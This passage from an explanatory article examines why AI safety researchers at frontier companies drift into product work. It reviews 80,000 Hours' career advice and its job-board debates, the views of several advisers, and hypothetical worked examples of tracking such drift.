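If preference is the main cause, people should also move into safety from other work. John Schulman, for example, worked mainly on reinforcement learning (training models through rewards), according to Ngo, and later led alignment at OpenAI. A tally of only the moves out of safety would make ordinary career changes look like a one-way loss of safety staff.

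Preference is a weak explanation because it fits almost any move that nobody protested about. A researcher who asks for a transfer after watching safety projects lose computing time for two years has expressed a preference, and so has one whose fears faded over lunch with optimistic colleagues. Ngo suspects that many people in the field want to do something that feels important and then favour the arguments for doing it. He includes his own decision to join OpenAI, which he attributes largely to money, prestige and closeness to power.

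### Which predictions the evidence can test

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What outsiders can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Technical overlap | Changed tasks under unchanged titles, mostly in work that products can use | Publications, where the company allows them |
| Pay and equity | People stay until equity vests, then leave | Departure dates, but seldom vesting dates |
| Changed views | Opinions shift before the work does, and more with time | Public writing from before and after joining |
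| Reorganisation | Moves cluster after mergers and closures | Dates of mergers and of senior moves |
| Preference | Moves at scattered times, into safety as well as out of it | Career histories of well-known staff |

Reorganisation is the easiest explanation to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI reassigned members of the superalignment and Mission Alignment teams when it closed them, but Mądry and Candela each left a Preparedness team that continued after their departure. Some clustering of moves around team closures is also to be expected, since closing a team forces its members to go somewhere and reporters pay more attention to safety staff in those weeks. The July 2026 merger allows a fairer test because, as far as is known, most people kept their tasks at first. If many of them are doing product work by the summer of 2027, and similar staff at companies without a merger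 are not, the merger would be a likely cause.

An outsider could test the pay explanation by checking whether departures cluster around hiring anniversaries, when equity often vests. Companies also give new grants to people they want to keep, which would blur the pattern. Even a clear pattern would be evidence about why people leave rather than why they change roles.

The explanation that people's views changed can be tested for the few who wrote down their opinions before joining, which most junior hires don't do. Carlsmith, for example, stated that he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about existential risk from misaligned AI, so readers will be able to compare his later writing with that statement.

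Overlap between safety and capabilities work may affect the most people, and it is the hardest explanation to check. The head of the Anthropic oversight team sometimes withholds commercially valuable work from publication. If other researchers do the same, papers are most likely to be missing where the overlap is greatest.

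## What career advisers recommend

Much of the published advice tells employees how to protect themselves, because usually only they and a few colleagues can see task drift. The most detailed is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review published that June and substantially updated in August 2024. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote on the EA Forum that they had decided in May 2024 to update it. Events over the previous year had made them more worried about people working for these companies, but they also wanted to explain why they still thought some people should. The review now also mentions events from 2025, though it lists no revision after August 2024.

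80,000 Hours' overall recommendation on working at frontier AI companies is "it's complicated". It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security, such as preventing model theft. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, including product, sales and fundraising, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. Someone who moves from a safety team to a product team has therefore usually left a job 80,000 Hours recommends for one it advises against.

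### Noticing that the job has changed

The review advises employees to "notice and take action" if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted, or if someone is guiding them towards a new role that seems harmful. It adds that 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. This is the first report of steering during hiring. The review doesn't name the companies or say how often this happened or whether anyone accepted. A recruiter might also suggest another role because it suits the applicant better.

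As Chughtai warned, noticing is the hard part, and some of the review's other safeguards could help. Its top recommendation is to stay in close contact with people outside the company who also care about catastrophic risks. A researcher might spend some working time with an outside safety group. The review also warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. For outside contact, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* invites people who work at a frontier company, or expect to soon, to speak to the organization's advisers.

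The review also recommends repeatedly checking whether one's own work is harmful and speaking up about the most important problems. It cautions that some objections could hurt chances of promotion, and suggests spending almost all working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. This is sensible advice for changing a colleague's mind, but it may not protect anyone from drift, because the researcher who handles a product request best is likely to get the next one.

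Finally, advisers recommend that employees keep enough money and enough outside influences to make quitting realistic. Carlsmith planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and cope if its shares lost value. One commenter asked why he would accept equity at all, when his job might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, which could cost him a huge sum. Refusing equity would reduce the conflict of interest more than saving would, but few advisers recommend it.

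According to the review, the people best suited to these jobs understand AI risks very well, question the effects of their own work, and can follow strict security rules. They are financially and psychologically prepared to leave, and less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. They also need good social skills if their job depends on persuading others. Applicants can easily check whether they have enough savings to leave, but their resistance to social pressure is harder to judge because most people probably think theirs is better than average.

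80,000 Hours discloses its ties to Anthropic in a note about an article linked in its review. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the article, cofounded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also cites a rating by AI Lab Watch, a site that compares companies' safety practices, which ranked Anthropic first. None of this shows that the ties shaped the advice, and the warning against most jobs covers Anthropic too. But someone choosing between Anthropic and a nonprofit has good reason to get a second opinion.

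### How the job board screens roles

80,000 Hours used to list a wider range of jobs at these companies. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the review, still defended listing roles outside safety, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. By July, the board listed only information security and direct safety work at OpenAI, Conor Barnes wrote in a comment on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He argued that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from leaking, and that the world would be better off if it succeeded. He thought safety researchers could also do very important work there, even if they lacked political power and had to "play second fiddle to capabilities work".

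Raemon wanted all OpenAI jobs removed from the job board. The company had promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, provided far less in Raemon's view, and then disbanded the team. It had also used exit agreements to keep former staff quiet. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and strong political skills might do good at OpenAI, but thought a public job board couldn't select for them. Raemon disagreed only weakly about the security jobs and called Barnes's position on them reasonable.

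Barnes replied that listing a job doesn't mean endorsing the employer, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be "straightforward lies". Raemon answered that a description can mislead without being a lie. OpenAI might be doing useful alignment research on current models, sincerely overestimating what it learned from that research, or using the word "alignment" for publicity, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Raemon's reply is strong, especially given role creep, because a description that was honest when written can be out of date within a year.

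Elizabeth's more practical objection was that OpenAI is so famous that anyone who learns of its vacancies only from 80,000 Hours is unlikely to contribute much to safety. She was therefore unsure whom the listings helped. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested splitting the job board into a list of employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a wider list of potentially useful jobs. Barnes rewrote the disclaimers within two days but kept the listings.

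The board's current policy follows the same reasoning, with 80,000 Hours stating that a listing endorses the role rather than the organisation. Reviewers normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they know the organisation and the type of role, and take longer or consult experts if they are unsure. Staff have told a critic that their policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and that they try to exclude jobs that are safety in name only. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would drop mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but it set no new rule for frontier companies.

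A minute is long enough to recognise a sales job but not to find out how a safety team's work has changed since last year, so a listing is better evidence about the advertised job than about what it will become. Barnes once removed the listings of another organisation, Manifund, without telling the public, so the absence of an announcement also means little. In June 2026 another board, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, was advertising OpenAI's Alignment Science researcher post, the type of job Raemon had doubted two years earlier.

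### Where advisers disagree

Rogero advises in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* never to join a frontier AI company, mainly because he thinks even safety work there helps the company scale up. He doesn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much, and warns that a binding agreement might stop a departing employee from taking an important alignment insight elsewhere. Anyone who accepts this advice won't need precautions against role creep, because they won't take the job.

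Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is very reasonable to take a safety job at a company if you have judged that it does legitimate safety work and your own work "will not effectively end up as capabilities work". But he strongly objects to joining OpenAI or DeepMind to build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) while helping to build the technology you fear. He estimated that hundreds of people, perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and he advised against becoming one of them. He said there are plenty of other places to get experience with AI.

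Role creep could undermine the condition Mowshowitz sets, and a candidate can't verify it on the day of the offer. His advice therefore implies checking again after joining, and leaving if the condition no longer holds.

Others are more accepting of capabilities jobs. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours put the question to 22 people it considered well informed and published the 11 answers it received. It chose people it knew to hold a range of views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

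One of them, listed as Expert 1, thought most people early in their careers should take a technical job at an AI company if it suited them better than their other options, because what they learned would probably do more good than their junior work on capabilities would do harm. The expert also expected that a fair proportion could shift their role towards safety, but warned that people can settle into a comfortable capabilities job and keep getting promoted while "never quite getting around to" the most important safety work.

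Expert 4 favoured learning skills in a capabilities role if the person kept friends who worried about AI risk and continued to read about it, and opposed it otherwise. Expert 5 rejected advancing capabilities and publishing the results, and warned against "paper-thin excuses" about such work's relevance to alignment. Expert 8 thought the line between safety and capabilities was often too blurred to guide decisions. If that is right, drift is also harder to notice, because people need some version of the line to tell whether they have crossed it.

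Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, told 80,000 Hours in a September 2025 interview that he would judge a safety project by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. He thinks safety work that doesn't make models at all more useful is probably bad safety work, since the goal is to get them to do what people want. Companies usually fix a safety fault by adding training data that targets it. That often works, but Nanda doesn't expect it to work for deception, so he wants safety teams to develop other tools before anyone urgently needs them. By his test, a safety researcher who spends the whole year on quick fixes before launches may have drifted into product work, even though every fix made a model safer.

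Nanda also recommends having a plan before joining. He thinks joining a frontier company simply out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that people can do much better if they know how they expect to have an effect, for instance by becoming a trusted technical adviser or supporting someone who already is one. He finds it hard to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and advises anyone who finds it as hard as he does not to join a company with less interest in safety. He says DeepMind's safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy", but he leads part of that team and may see more freedom than a new hire would.

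### Written reasons to quit

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, wrote down conditions under which he would leave, some before he started and others as new issues arose. Some are fixed, and others depend on his judgement at the time. He won't publish the full list, but his examples include concluding that Anthropic is bad for the world overall, losing trust in its leaders' integrity, and a severe or wilful violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. He has also committed not to count his pay or the donations he has pledged as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

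That last condition proved hard to apply. After Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, critics asked whether it had crossed Hatfield-Dodds's line, since many people had understood the old commitments as promises. He replied that updating a policy and violating it "are completely different actions", and that he thought the new version was better. He gave examples of what would count, such as knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report or retaliating against someone who reported a breach. His critics still thought the company had misled people about how firm its commitments were.

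A company can weaken a condition tied to its policy by rewriting the policy. The examples he has shared also concern Anthropic's conduct rather than his own tasks, so they wouldn't be triggered if his role gradually changed at a company that otherwise behaved well. Someone worried about drift needs at least one condition about their own work.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has an offer from a seven-person safety team that develops ways to detect deception in models. The table lists what she might ask and do. The answers and numbers are invented, and the last column separates published advice from inference.

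| Step | What she learns or does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who can reassign her | Her manager can change her projects; a director can move her without her consent | Inference from the 80,000 Hours warning about changed roles |
| Ask what happened to former members | Of nine in three years, three left the company, two joined other safety teams and four went to product teams | Inference from the reported cases |
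| Check what the team published | Two papers on deception in the past year, four the year before | Barnes's test for listing a team |
| Write down what would make her leave | More than half her time over six months on work she wouldn't choose for safety reasons | Written conditions from Hatfield-Dodds; the threshold is inference |
| Review her work with someone outside | A friend at a nonprofit reads her work diary every three months | Outside contact and repeated review from 80,000 Hours; the diary is inference |
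| Prepare to quit | She saves eight months of living costs | Readiness to quit from 80,000 Hours; the amount is inference |

She can't decide whether to accept from the four moves to product teams alone, because she doesn't know why they happened. She contacts two of the four people. One had wanted a change, and the other moved after the team lost most of its computing time. She can ask the director about that loss before she signs. She should also ask what would happen if her manager left, since the manager is promising her research freedom and may not be there to provide it. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but ended up running the team after its leader stepped down a few months later.

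She takes the job. In her first four quarters, product requests take up 20%, 35%, 55% and 60% of her time. No single increase looks alarming, but the average for the second half of the year is 57.5%, which is over her limit. Without a written limit, she would probably have compared each quarter with the one before and carried on.

A weakness of this method is that she decides what counts as safety work. If her views have shifted along with her tasks, she may record a month spent making the chatbot more persuasive as research on honesty, so the friend should read the diary as well as the percentages.

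### Barnes's tests on a divided team

Barnes said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research "within something like a year" or changed its stated goal in a way that reduced the focus on safety. He gave these as examples of what might change his mind, not as a complete method.

In a hypothetical case, a company has a team of 12 that studies catastrophic risks. In January 2027 the company divides the team's members among its biology, cybersecurity and product groups, but leaves the team's stated goal on its website. This resembles the disputed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2026, except that nobody has shown that Preparedness members went into product work.

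The second test doesn't detect anything, because the stated goal hasn't changed. The first is slow. If the last paper the team wrote before the split comes out in September 2027, a full year without published research won't have passed until September 2028, 20 months after the split. All 12 people could spend those 20 months working mainly on products, and the job board could still be listing vacancies under the old description.

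The publication test can also wrongly fail a team that still works full time on safety, if the company stops letting the team publish or the researchers hold back papers for fear of helping competitors.

Both tests rely on what a company chooses to make public, so they don't show who now sets the members' tasks, how much time the members spend on the stated goal, or whether anyone still has the authority to object to a release. A job board could ask the company about all of these, though that would take more than a minute. A candidate with an offer is in a better position to ask, and can also ask people who have left the team.
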